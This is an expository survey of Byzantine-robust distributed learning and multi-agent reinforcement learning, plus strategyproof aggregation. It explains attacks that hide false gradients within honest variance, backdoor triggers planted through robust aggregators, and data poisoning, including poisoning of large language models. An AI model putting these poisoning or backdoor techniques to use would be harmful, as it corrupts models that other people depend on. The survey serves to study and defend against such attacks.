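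Allouah and colleagues also ran an experiment with 10 honest agents and between one and nine Byzantine ones, training a simple classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each agent had examples of only one digit, which is about as uneven as data can get. The Byzantine agents used a crude attack, reversing the sign of their gradients. All four of the robust rules above failed to converge once the Byzantine share exceeded one quarter, even though the coordinator first mixed the reports in a way described below. A better rule might still cope, but the experiment shows that a rule described as tolerating any share below half can fail at a little over a quarter.

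### Attacks hidden in the honest spread

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that small changes to many parameters work better than the extreme values early defences assumed an attacker had to send. The paper's attacker assumes that the honest values of each parameter follow a bell curve. It estimates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ from the data of the agents it controls, so it doesn't need to see anyone else's reports. All its agents then send μ + zσ.

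Whether the false value is accepted depends on z, the number of standard deviations it lies above the mean. An attacker that controls 24 of 50 agents needs two more for a majority of 26, so it looks for a value that about two honest agents will exceed by chance. Two out of 50 is 4 per cent, the share of a bell curve that lies more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. With z = 1.75, the false value will probably be the median. Each round's shift is modest, but the shifts add up because they all point the same way, whereas honest noise cancels out over time.

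Baruch and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 51 agents of which about a fifth were corrupt. The classifier reached 59.6 per cent accuracy without an attack. With a shift of one standard deviation, training with Krum lost 66 per cent of that accuracy. Bulyan, which uses Krum to select gradients and then takes their trimmed mean, lost 52 per cent, and the trimmed mean alone lost 45 per cent. The plain average lost only 28 per cent, because it diluted the false reports among the honest ones. By the paper's formula, a fifth of the agents could set the median only with a shift of about half a standard deviation, so the defensive rules lost accuracy even when the false reports were shifted too far to become the median.

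The same trick can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model give an answer of the attacker's choice. With 12 of 51 agents corrupt, the three robust rules produced CIFAR-10 models that misclassified 81 to 95 per cent of images carrying a small bright square in one corner, compared with only 7 per cent under plain averaging. Plain averaging is still unsafe, because a single large false report is enough to ruin it. In a separate run on MNIST with stronger settings, the backdoor worked on every marked image under plain averaging too.

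*Fall of Empires* (2019) describes an attack on the direction of the training step. Training lowers the loss only if the combined gradient points broadly the same way as the true one, meaning that their inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries) is positive. In the paper's one-parameter example, three honest agents send gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two liars send −4 and −2. The honest mean is 0.1, but the median of all five is −0.1, so the coordinator moves the parameter in the wrong direction. This happens even though the median satisfies convex-hull validity, since it is a value that an honest agent reported.

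To attack Krum, all the liars send −ε times the honest mean, where ε is small and positive. These vectors get low scores because they are identical to each other and close to the honest ones. The paper proves that if honest agents outnumber Byzantine ones by three, and there are enough honest agents for the chosen ε, Krum's expected output points against the true gradient. This is consistent with the original theorem, in which Blanchard and colleagues guarantee the right direction only if n > 2f + 2 and the true gradient is longer than η√d·σ, where d is the number of parameters, σ is the noise per parameter, and η depends on n and f. For seven agents and f = 2, η is about 7.3. Near the end of training, the true gradient becomes short, and the condition fails unless the agents use very large samples.

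### Momentum and mixing

If lies hide in the honest spread, the obvious reply is to shrink it. One part of the spread is sampling noise, because each agent computes its gradient on a random sample. Agents can reduce this part by reporting a running average of their gradients, called momentum, which they update in each round as

m ← βm + (1 − β)g.

With β = 0.9, noise that is independent from round to round eventually falls to less than a quarter of its original standard deviation. A consistent small lie does not average out, so it becomes easier to distinguish from the honest reports. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) uses this effect for defence by applying robust rules to the running averages.

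Momentum does not help with lasting differences in data. To handle these, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed bucketing, in which the coordinator shuffles the reports into small random groups, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the averages. The averages differ less than the reports do, but an unlucky shuffle can spread liars across a large share of the groups.

Allouah and colleagues, in *Fixing by Mixing*, replaced the shuffle with nearest-neighbour mixing. Before applying the rule, the coordinator replaces each report with the average of the n − f reports closest to it, including itself. If the rule alone has coefficient κ, mixing followed by the rule has a coefficient of at most 8f/(n − f)·(κ + 1). For the median with 10 liars among 1,000 agents, mixing lowers the guaranteed coefficient from 4.1 to about 0.4.

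They compared the methods on MNIST with 17 agents, four of them Byzantine, and very uneven data. The Byzantine agents used five attacks, including optimised versions of those from *A Little Is Enough* and *Fall of Empires*. The table gives each method's accuracy, in per cent, under the attack that lowered it most. Without Byzantine agents, training reached 98 per cent.

| Rule | Alone | After bucketing | After nearest-neighbour mixing |
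|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |

Under its worst attack, Krum alone did no better than guessing among the ten digits, which gives 10 per cent accuracy. All the runs used momentum with β = 0.9, which evidently wasn't enough to prevent this. Mixing clearly helped, though not against every attack. Under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, mixing lowered the geometric median's accuracy from 92 to 81 per cent.

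There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. They are the best accuracy reached at any point during training, and a coordinator without trustworthy test data could not identify that point. The theorem also doesn't explain the gain. With four liars among 17 agents, mixing raises the guaranteed κ for the median from about 8 to 23, which is a weaker guarantee. Mixing worked better here than anyone has proved it must, and an attacker who designs against it might be able to exploit that gap.

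### Where attacks and defences stand

*FoggyTrust* (2026) still describes Krum, the trimmed mean and the median as vulnerable to careful attacks. It cites a framework by Fang and colleagues for adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. The attacker solves an optimisation problem to push the shared model as far as possible against the direction of an honest update, within the limits of what the rule in use will let through. The versions aimed at Krum and the trimmed mean severely reduced the performance of both.

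An attack may need only a few agents, and they may not have to coordinate. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025), which proposes a new method of removing outlying gradients, cites studies in which 5 per cent of participants were enough for an effective poisoning attack. *XFED* (2026) presents an attack on robust federated classifiers in which the attackers do not collude. A defence that looks for suspiciously similar reports would have little to detect in such an attack.

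Researchers are still proposing defenses for uneven data, such as the rule in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026). Others are proving guarantees for rules already in use. Engineers often use MultiKrum, which averages the m gradients with the lowest Krum scores, because it performs better than Krum in experiments. In 2022, *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* bounded the error of a slightly adapted MultiKrum by a multiple of the largest distance between two honest gradients. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) instead bound the error in terms of the honest gradients' spread, which gives MultiKrum a proven κ. For 10 liars among 1,000 agents, they show that κ is at most 1.3 for MultiKrum with m = n − f and at most 5.9 for Krum. The trimmed mean has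 an older and much stronger guarantee, with κ at most 0.06.

Better rules can bring such guarantees closer to the limit of f/(n − 2f), but they can't go below that limit or remove the error caused by differences among honest participants' data. To do better, a coordinator needs evidence besides the gradients, such as a small trusted dataset on which to test each update.

### Poisoned data

An agent can also do harm while computing every gradient correctly. If someone has relabelled its pictures of 3s as 8s, the gradient it reports will train the model to confuse the two digits. The owner of the data may be the attacker, or may not know about the change. Researchers call this data poisoning, and it can affect any system that learns from shared records, including reinforcement-learning agents that pass experience to each other.

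Whether poisoned data are as powerful as a false gradient depends on the loss function and on what the attacker can change. Suppose the model predicts a single number θ, and its loss on an example y is (θ − y)²/2. The gradient is θ − y, so an attacker that can choose any y can produce any gradient it wants in a given round, and poisoned data are just as powerful. In logistic regression, the gradient on one example is (p − y)x, where x is the input, y is a label of 0 or 1, and p is the predicted probability of label 1. Since p − y always lies between −1 and 1, an attacker that can change only the label cannot make the gradient longer than x, while a Byzantine agent can report a gradient of any length.

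An attacker who poisons data is also less able to adapt from round to round. A false gradient can depend on what the honest agents have just sent, as it does in *Fall of Empires*, but an agent with a fixed poisoned dataset has to send whatever gradient those data produce at the current parameters. It cannot choose a new false report each round unless someone keeps changing the data.

*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) proves that, under one robust rule, Byzantine agents can do more damage than poisoned data to generalisation, which is how well a model performs on examples outside its training data. Poisoned gradients still come from the loss function, so small changes in the parameters produce only limited changes in the gradients. Byzantine agents can send arbitrary vectors, which need not behave that way.

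In experiments, the difference in harm between false gradients and flipped labels can shrink or even reverse. Allouah and colleagues included label flipping among their five attacks on MNIST. With nearest-neighbour mixing, it was fairly harmless, and all four rules kept at least 93 per cent accuracy. Without mixing, it cut the trimmed mean's accuracy to 37 per cent, while the attacks from *A Little Is Enough* and *Fall of Empires* left it at 76 and 70 per cent. The results varied a lot between runs, but flipped labels can evidently do serious harm without false gradients. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) examines attacks that choose which labels to flip in order to do more harm. Bareilles and colleagues cite work suggesting that the two kinds of attack are equivalent in some settings, and evidence that a nearly constant number of poisoned samples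 can affect a large language model, however much clean data it trains on.

Robust rules may even be the wrong response to flipped labels. According to the title of a 2025 article in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, the mean is more robust than "robust aggregators" under label poisoning when agents' data differ. This is plausible because the mean dilutes poisoned gradients if they cannot be very long, while a rule that discards unusual reports may throw away honest ones. The mean did best against the modest lie in the two-parameter example for the same reason.

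The distinction between false gradients and poisoned data matters most for a coordinator that can inspect the agents' computations. If special hardware could prove that each agent ran the correct program on its stored data, it would prevent false gradients, but every poisoned dataset would still pass the check.

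## False reports and hostile actions in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning agent acts in an environment whose state might be, for example, the positions of all the robots in a warehouse. In each step, the agent's action earns a reward and moves the environment to a new state, which depends partly on chance. An episode is a run of such steps from start to finish. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A value estimate is a forecast of the total future reward from a state, and a Q-value is the same forecast for taking a particular action in that state.

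During training, a Byzantine agent can send its teammates false experience or false value estimates so that they adopt a bad policy. After training, it can take harmful actions itself. Robust averaging helps against false reports, but harmful actions need a different kind of defence.

### Pooling experience when some agents lie

*Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that explore separate copies of one environment and report to a coordinator. Some agents are Byzantine, meaning they may collude and send arbitrary data in any quantity. For every state and action, the coordinator needs the mean of the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. An honest agent with more observations should carry more weight in that mean, but a Byzantine agent can gain weight by overstating how many observations it has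 made.

The paper's estimator, Weighted-Clique, deals with this in four steps:

1. Find the (2f + 1)-th largest batch of observations, and count every larger batch as if it had only that size.
2. Around each agent's reported mean, draw an interval that extends σ√(2 ln(2n/δ)/N) to either side. N is the agent's reduced batch size, σ measures the noise in one observation, and δ is the accepted probability of failure.
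3. Find the largest set of agents whose intervals all have a point in common.
4. Average the means of those agents, weighted by their reduced batch sizes.

Suppose five honest agents report means of 9, 10, 10, 11 and 11. One has made 400 observations and the others 100 each, while two liars claim a million each. The fifth-largest batch has 100 observations, so the coordinator treats all seven agents as having 100. With σ = 10 and δ = 0.05, each interval extends about 3.4 to either side of the reported mean. If both liars report a mean of 1,000, their intervals don't overlap with any honest agent's, so the coordinator drops them and gets 10.2. If both report 14, their intervals overlap with all the honest ones, and the result rises to 11.3. If both report 16, their intervals miss the one around 9 but overlap with the other four. The largest set of overlapping intervals then includes both liars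 and leaves out an honest agent, which raises the result to 12.3.

This damage shrinks as the agents gather data. With 10,000 observations per agent, the intervals are ten times narrower, and the liars have to stay much closer to the honest reports. For equal batches of N observations, Chen and colleagues prove an error of order

(σ/√N) · (1/√n + (f/n)√ln n),

which falls to zero as N grows. In shared model training, by contrast, a permanent error remained because honest agents had different data. Here all honest agents sample the same environment, so their reports differ only by noise, and noise averages out within each batch. Robots that work in different warehouses would not meet this condition. The coordinator also has to know which agent sent which observations. If it received them in one anonymous pile, an error of order σf/n would remain however large the pile grew.

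The estimator doesn't make full use of honest agents' data, since it gives the agent with 400 observations no more weight than one with 100. Chen and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Even if a few honest agents had unlimited data, no estimator could guarantee a very small error.

To find a policy, the coordinator works backwards from the last step of an episode, using the estimator to get a mean and an error bound for every state and action. If the agents can still explore, the coordinator adds the error bound to the mean, which makes them try actions they know little about. If it has only old records, it subtracts the bound, which steers the policy away from actions with little data.

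For agents that are still exploring, the paper bounds the regret, which is the total reward that the honest agents lose compared with the best policy. Over K episodes it is at most of order

(1 + f/√n) · H²S√(AnK),

apart from logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Because this grows only with the square root of K, the loss per episode tends to zero. With 100 agents, ten liars at most double the bound.

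The guarantee requires n ≥ 3f + 1, the same condition as for Byzantine agreement, although the agents here don't need to agree on anything. The estimator needs data from at least 2f + 1 agents, and the liars may send none, so there must be at least 2f + 1 honest agents, which means n − f ≥ 2f + 1.

Old records create another problem, because the honest agents may not all have visited the same states. If fewer than 2f + 1 agents supply data on an action in some state, the coordinator ignores their reports about it. An agent that is alone in discovering a danger therefore cannot warn the others, just as the only agent to observe 14 could not move the group's estimate past 11. All these results are for environments small enough to list every state in a table. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to function approximation, in which a model such as a neural network estimates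 the values.

### Sharing value estimates without a coordinator

Agents without a coordinator can pass their Q-values to their neighbours in a network. Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, consider agents that all see the same state and joint action, while each knows only its own costs. The goal is to minimise the group's average cost. Each agent corrects its Q-values after every new cost and also moves them towards its neighbours'. Without an attack, all the agents arrive at the Q-values optimal for the group.

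In earlier resilient versions, each agent discarded its neighbours' most extreme values, much as a trimmed mean does. Lee and Panagou point out that this can make the exchange one-sided, because an agent may discard a neighbour's value while the neighbour still uses the agent's. The estimates then settle near the optimal values but not on them, and a small error can make the wrong action look best.

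Their method instead tests whether copies of a value match. Each agent sends its Q-value to its neighbours, then forwards the values it has received. An attacker can alter or block messages on up to F links in each round. A corrupted link can deceive the agents at both ends, so up to 2F agents may hold a false copy after the first round, and the attacker can insert up to F more false copies in the second. An agent therefore accepts a value only if it receives at least 3F + 1 identical copies.

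Two agents that exchange values must share at least 6F + 1 neighbours, counting themselves, so that enough genuine copies get through. The attacker can spoil 2F of these copies in the first round and F in the second, which leaves 3F + 1 genuine copies. Two agents that share fewer neighbours than this must share none, or the attacker could make the exchange one-sided. If the pairs that exchange values also connect the whole network, every agent's Q-values converge to the optimal ones with probability 1.

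Lee and Panagou simulated ten robots that had to learn which pair to send to each of six sequential tasks. In every round, an attacker corrupted one randomly chosen link by inserting the value 10,000, far above the initial Q-values of between 0 and 50. Lee and Panagou's method found the best pair for all six tasks, while an earlier resilient method chose the wrong pair for four. Their method needed a nearly complete network, with 42 of the 45 possible links, to withstand one corrupted link at a time.

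The method assumes that every agent is honest, despite the word "fully" in the title. An agent that sent the same false Q-value to all its neighbours would pass the test, because all the copies would match. Lee and Panagou deliberately chose the weaker attacker, citing a proof that honest agents generally cannot find the exact optimum when other agents may be Byzantine.

### Reports of what a team did

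Learners may also rely on reports about other agents' actions. In *Distributed Team Orchestration via Supervisor Networks* by Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), several teams compete, and each agent can observe only its own teammates. Every team reports its joint actions to at least one supervisor. The supervisors exchange estimates of how each team tends to play and pass them to the agents, who use them to choose their actions.

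These estimates can be wrong even if nobody lies, because each supervisor hears directly from only some of the teams. Byzantine teams add to the error by reporting actions they did not take. A team that always attacks from the north but reports attacks from the south could lead its rivals to defend the wrong side.

Zhu and colleagues give an algorithm that identifies Byzantine teams with high probability, though supervisors may still trust a liar or reject an honest team. They judge the outcome by how much each honest team could gain by switching to its best strategy while all the other teams kept theirs, and they prove an upper limit on the sum of these gains in the long run. If the sum is small, the honest teams are responding well to how the Byzantine teams play, but they may still do much worse than they would if there were no Byzantine teams.

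A team counts as honest in this model if it reports its actions truthfully, however harmful those actions are.

### Why filtering messages does not stop a harmful action

The designer of a group of agents can choose how to combine their reports, but can't choose how their actions combine in the environment. Suppose seven robots carry a pane of glass and each reports its height above the floor. If one robot falsely reports a height of 1,000 metres, this has little effect on the median. But if that robot lets go, the pane may fall, even if all seven sent truthful messages until then. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, say the usual Byzantine defences are not enough because screening messages cannot undo the damage an action causes.

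The other agents can protect the task only through their own actions. They can avoid plans that one member could ruin, or change their behaviour once they suspect a teammate. Both are harder if they don't know which teammate is the traitor, or whether there is one.

### An unknown traitor as a Bayesian game

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) treats this uncertainty as a Bayesian game, in which players do not know each other's types and act on how likely each type is. Each agent is either loyal or an adversary for the whole episode, and an adversary chooses its actions to minimize the team's reward.

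Each loyal agent keeps a belief p(θ | history), where θ records who is loyal and the history contains everything the agent has observed and done. It chooses the policy π that maximises

E_{θ ~ p(θ | history)} [ min over adversary policies of V_θ(s) ],

where V_θ(s) is the value of the current state s if θ is true. The agent thus assumes that any traitor will do its worst, but weights each suspect by how likely that agent now seems to be the traitor. Some earlier methods kept using the probabilities from before the episode, and others treated every teammate as hostile.

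The paper's smallest test environment shows why an agent's beliefs about its partner matter. Two agents play 100 rounds and earn a reward for choosing the same action in one state and different actions in the other. An agent that follows a fixed convention can win every round with a loyal partner, but a traitor that knows the convention can make it lose every round. Flipping a coin wins half the rounds on average with either partner. The agent should therefore follow the convention if it thinks its partner is probably loyal, and flip coins otherwise. If it started out believing there was a 20 per cent chance that its partner was a traitor and never updated that belief, it would keep following the convention and lose every round to a traitor.

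Li and colleagues prove that acting on updated beliefs eventually does at least as well against a worst-case adversary as acting on the original probabilities. The proof relies on beliefs converging to the truth over unlimited time. An episode may end before that happens, and a traitor that cooperates until the decisive moment gives the others little evidence to update on. Real agents also can't update their beliefs exactly, because that would require knowing their teammates' policies. Li and colleagues therefore train a neural network to estimate from an agent's history which teammate is the adversary.

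During training, the adversary learns faster than the loyal agents, so they always face an opponent that has adapted to them. To test the methods, Li and colleagues froze the loyal agents' policies and trained a new adversary to exploit them, taking over each agent in turn. They repeated this for five training runs of each method. The table's last column gives their method's average advantage over the others across a wider set of disturbances, including random actions and corrupted observations.

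| Environment | Team | Attackers per episode | Highest achievable reward with a worst-case attacker | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | 2 agents | 1 | 50 | 5.81% |
| Level-Based Foraging, in which agents must cooperate to collect food | 4 agents | 1 | 1.0 | 5.88% |
| StarCraft II, a combat video game | 4 units against 3 enemies | 1 | 20 | 25.45% |

Against the worst-case attacker, the belief-based method came close to the highest achievable reward in all three environments. It did as well as a version given the traitor's identity.

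The StarCraft battles show how a traitor can do harm without sending a false message. In one battle, it walked away from the fighting and drew two teammates after it, leaving the third to face three enemies alone. In another, it advanced as if to help. Two damaged teammates retreated, believing an ally was coming, and the enemy destroyed another weakened unit that they had left exposed. Both teams had trained with other methods, whereas teams trained with the belief-based method kept concentrating their fire and sent healthy units forward to shield damaged ones.

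These traitors could not shoot their own side in StarCraft, and Li and colleagues switched off collisions in the foraging game so that an adversary could not block anyone's path. The experiments therefore test resistance to a teammate that misleads others or withholds help, but not to one that attacks them directly.

### When traitors see the plan first

Sun and Wang study a more dangerous adversary than the one in the Bayesian game, which acts at the same moment as its teammates. A central policy announces a joint action, and a coalition of compromised agents replaces its own part of that action before anyone carries it out. The coalition has the same members in every episode. The team sees the announced joint action, the reward and the next state, but it never learns who belongs to the coalition or what the coalition did. Sun and Wang call this model a Byzantine team MDP. An MDP, or Markov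 decision process, is the standard model of states, actions and rewards.

If the team knew the coalition and the effect of every joint action, it could find the safest plan by working backwards from the last step:

V_h(s) = max_a min_u E[ r + V_{h+1}(s′) ].

Here a is the planned joint action in step h, u is what the coalition does instead of its part of a, r is the reward and s′ is the next state. Randomizing the plan no longer helps, because the coalition sees the planned action before it acts. Sun and Wang prove that a deterministic policy is good enough in this case. If the coalition must act before it sees the plan, randomness can be essential.

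In practice, the team has to learn from experience, and it may not learn from it what a compromised agent could do. Suppose one of two agents is compromised and the other can go left or right. In one possible world, the compromised agent can ruin the task whenever its partner goes left, and in another, whenever its partner goes right. If it never does so while the team is learning, the team earns the full reward of 1 in every episode, and its records are the same in both worlds. No learning method can tell from these records which direction is safe, so in at least one of the worlds, any method will choose the vulnerable direction at least half the time on average.

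Sun and Wang measure this failure as security regret. For each episode, they take the highest reward that any policy could guarantee against the coalition and subtract the reward that the team's policy guarantees. In the left-or-right example, the regret over K episodes totals at least K/2 in one of the worlds, although the team loses no reward. This holds even if the team knows which agent is compromised.

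They also give a learning algorithm whose expected security regret is at most of order

H²S√(AK) + E[D],

apart from logarithmic factors, where A is now the number of joint actions. D is the response gap, the additional reward that the coalition could have destroyed with its worst response to the same policies. If the coalition always does its worst, D is zero and the average regret per episode tends to zero. The guarantee is therefore stronger against a coalition that attacks at full strength than against one that waits.

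The bound is also far from practical. For seven agents with two actions each (128 joint actions), ten states and ten steps per episode, the explicit version of the bound improves on the trivial limit of HK only after about three trillion episodes. The algorithm may learn much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Each episode also requires a difficult planning calculation, which Sun and Wang assume the team can carry out.

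### What preparing for a traitor costs

The loss in ordinary performance depends on how much the best plan relies on every member. Suppose an ambitious plan earns 10 if all seven agents cooperate and nothing if one is a traitor, while a cautious plan earns 7 in either case. A team that prepares for the worst always chooses the cautious plan and gives up 3 in every episode without a traitor. A team that acts on its beliefs chooses the ambitious plan if it thinks the probability of a traitor is below 30 per cent.

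When there was no attacker, agents that Li and colleagues had prepared for one did about as well as agents trained with MAPPO, the standard algorithm on which they built their method. But their StarCraft team had four units against three, so it could spare one. A team can't do that in a task that needs every agent.

Training takes longer too, because any subset of the agents might be hostile. With seven agents, there are 127 possible hostile subsets. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) argues that methods that train against many of these subsets cannot explore each one properly, while those that treat all agents as hostile tend to produce overly pessimistic policies.

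The paper instead trains agents without any adversary and subtracts λ · I(history; action) from the reward, where I is mutual information, a measure of how much an agent's actions depend on what it has seen. Agents trained this way react less to their teammates, so a misbehaving teammate has less influence on them. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the adjusted reward is a lower bound on a combined measure of performance with and without traitors.

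In tests on six StarCraft tasks and a simulated robot swarm, agents trained with the method withstood worst-case adversaries better than agents trained against such adversaries, and they took less time to train. On real robots, the method beat its best competitor by 14.29 per cent. With a well-chosen λ, performance without an adversary improved slightly. Too large a λ would make agents ignore teammates they need to work with, so the designer still has to decide how much cooperation to risk for protection against an adversary.

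## Misreporting for gain

The defences described so far assume a limit on the number of faulty agents, so they help little if every agent can gain from a false report. Economists instead look for rules under which agents gain nothing by lying.

Suppose that 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 and 14 are now the preferred speeds of seven robots travelling together. Each robot wants the group's speed to be as close as possible to its own preferred speed, called its ideal point, and may misreport that point to get a better result.

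Under the mean, honest reports give a speed of 11, but the robot that prefers 14 can get exactly 14 by reporting 35. The robot that prefers 9 can then bring the mean down to 9 by reporting −26, and the adjustments continue without end. If reports must lie between 0 and 100, the adjustments stop at the only stable outcome, where the robot that prefers 14 reports 98 and the other six report 0, for a mean of 14. Those six all want to go slower, but they are already reporting the lowest number allowed.

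When the group uses the median, the seventh robot cannot raise the result above 11. Any report of 11 or more leaves the median at 11, and a lower report can only reduce it.

A rule F is strategyproof if no single agent ever gains by misreporting. For every agent with ideal point t, every false report s and every list r of the other agents' reports,

|F(t, r) − t| ≤ |F(s, r) − t|.

Because r can be anything, an agent doesn't have to guess whether the others are honest. The definition alone is easy to satisfy, since a rule that always returned 11 would be strategyproof. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) therefore also requires unanimity when it applies such rules to disagreements over how an AI system should behave. If all agents have the same preferences, the rule must choose the outcome they most prefer.

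### Why nobody gains by lying to a median

Take an odd number n of agents, and let m be the median when one particular agent honestly reports its ideal point t.

1. If t = m, the agent already has the outcome it wants.
2. If t > m, at least (n + 1)/2 of the reports are no higher than m, and the agent's own report is not among them.
3. Whatever the agent sends instead, those reports still form a majority, so the new median is no higher than m.
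4. The outcome therefore stays at m or moves further from t.
5. If t < m, the same argument applies with "higher" and "lower" exchanged.

This proof needs only single-peaked preferences, meaning that each agent has one ideal point and likes outcomes less the further they lie from it on either side. The result fails without them. For example, a robot that vibrates badly at 11 might like 14 best, 10 second and 11 least. If it honestly reports 14, the outcome is 11, but if it falsely reports 9, the outcome is 10, which it prefers.

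When the number of agents is even, taking the midpoint of the two middle reports can let an agent gain by misreporting. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, give the example of two agents that prefer 0 and 1. If both report truthfully, the midpoint is 0.5, but the first agent can move it to 0 by reporting −1. Always taking the lower of the two middle values prevents this.

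In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) considered agents that have single-peaked preferences and report only their ideal points. He proved that every strategyproof rule that is efficient and treats all agents alike is the median of their n reports and n − 1 fixed ballots, which the designer chooses in advance. With six fixed ballots at 12, the seven robots travel at 12 unless all of them want to go slower or all want to go faster. With six extremely high ballots, the rule returns the highest of the seven reports.

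### Several numbers at once

A coordinate-wise median is still strategyproof if every agent wants to minimise the straight-line distance to its ideal vector, because moving any one coordinate closer to the ideal always helps. It is no longer strategyproof when an agent's preferred value for one coordinate depends on another. Suppose three agents set the speeds of a robot's left and right wheels, and two of them report (0, 0) and (0, 1). The third agent's ideal is (1, 1), but it cares most that the speeds match, so that the robot doesn't turn in circles. If it honestly reports (1, 1), the median is (0, 1), but if it falsely reports (1, 0), the median is (0, 0), which it prefers.

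Moulin left open the case of several dimensions. *Single-peakedness and strategy-proofness of generalized median voter schemes* later identified a maximal set of preferences under which a given median rule remains strategyproof. This set is a variation on single-peakedness.

The coordinate-wise median can also produce an outcome that makes no sense. If three agents each want to spend a whole budget on a different project, they report (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the rule returns (0, 0, 0), which spends nothing. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the reports, returns (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), but it isn't strategyproof. Kim and Roush proved in 1984 that, in two dimensions, generalised coordinate-wise medians are the only strategyproof rules that treat agents alike and respond continuously to their reports.

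The geometric median works as if each report pulled the outcome towards itself with the same force, however far away it is, and the outcome rested where the pulls cancel. As *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) points out, moving a report directly away from the outcome therefore does not change it. To gain by misreporting, an agent has to change the direction in which its report pulls.

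Suppose one agent is at (0, 0), a second is so far to the right that it pulls the outcome horizontally, and a third prefers (0, 3.46). If the third agent is honest, the outcome is (1, 1.73), which is 2 from the point it prefers. If it reports (0, 5.20) instead, the outcome moves to (1.5, 2.60), only 1.73 from that point. Honesty therefore leaves the agent 1.15 times as far from its preferred point as lying does, which is the ratio El-Mhamdi and colleagues find for this kind of arrangement.

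They also prove that this ratio has no upper limit in general. The ratio is extreme only when the other reports fall almost on a line and the liar's ideal point is in a very precise place, so large gains should be rare. They prove that if many agents' reports are drawn independently from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions, the ratio is at most about 1 + α with high probability. The value of α depends on how unevenly the total distance curves around the geometric median. If the curvature is four times as large in the most curved direction as in the least curved, α is between 0.25 and 3.

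That guarantee may weaken once agents misreport for gain. An agent's best false report usually lies closer to the dimensions on which the other agents disagree most. If everyone lies in this way, the reports become more lopsided, and agents gain even more by lying. Rescaling the dimensions before taking the geometric median can remove the incentive to lie in large groups, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open how to find the right scaling, or whether it always exists.

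### Robust rules and strategyproof rules

A Byzantine guarantee holds whatever motives agents have for misreporting, as long as at most f of them do so. Strategyproofness removes one specified motive for misreporting from every agent, however many are selfish, as long as each acts alone. The example of the seven robots shows that neither property implies the other.

| Rule | Result of honest reports | Can one Byzantine agent push the result as far as it likes? | Can one selfish agent gain by lying? |
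|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11 | Yes | Yes; the robot that prefers 14 reports 35 and gets 14 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping two reports at each end | 10.7 | No | Yes; a robot that prefers 11 reports 12 and gets 11 |
| Median | 11 | No | No |
| Highest report | 14 | Yes | No |

The trimmed mean withstands two Byzantine robots, but robots near the middle can gain from small lies. Taking the highest report is strategyproof because the robot that prefers 14 already gets that speed and the others could only raise it. No selfish robot would report 1,000, but a robot with a broken sensor might, and the whole group would then try to travel at that speed.

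Researchers have begun to combine the two concerns in facility location, the problem of where to build something everyone wants nearby. The survey *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (2021) covers the classical version, in which every agent may lie about its location. *Strategic Facility Location with Limited Liars* (2026) assumes that only some agents are strategic and that the planner doesn't know which. *Mechanism Design with Outliers and Predictions* (2025) lets the planner ignore a fixed number of agents when calculating the total distance, but still requires that no agent can gain by lying.

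### Competitors that train a model together

In shared training, an agent may gain directly from making the other agents' models worse. Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, study firms that pool data but compete for the same customers. In the simplest version, n firms estimate a mean. Each reports the average of its own data, and a server returns the average of all the reports. A firm's reward is

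(average squared error of the other firms) − λ · (its own squared error),

where λ measures how much it cares about its own accuracy.

Suppose one firm adds random noise with an average squared length of α² to its report. The server's average moves by 1/n of the noise, so the other firms' squared error rises by α²/n² if they trust the server fully. The firm knows what it added and can subtract it, so its own estimate is no less accurate. More noise is always better for it, and Dorner and colleagues prove that no equilibrium exists in which all the distortions are finite. If firms can add only a limited amount of unbiased noise, they all add the maximum, but their errors remain of the same order as under full cooperation.

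The proposed remedy is a fine. Firm i pays C‖mᵢ − m̄‖², where mᵢ is its report, m̄ is the average report and C is a constant, and the server divides each fine equally among the other firms. The noise moves the firm's report away from the average by (n − 1)/n of its length, which costs the firm Cα²(n − 1)²/n². It also moves the average away from everyone else's report, which brings the firm Cα²/n² from their fines. Lying therefore costs more than it gains if

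C((n − 1)² − 1) > 1.

With seven firms, any C above 1/35 makes honesty an equilibrium, with errors as small as if everyone had been honest from the start. This guarantee is weaker than strategyproofness because it assumes the other firms are honest too.

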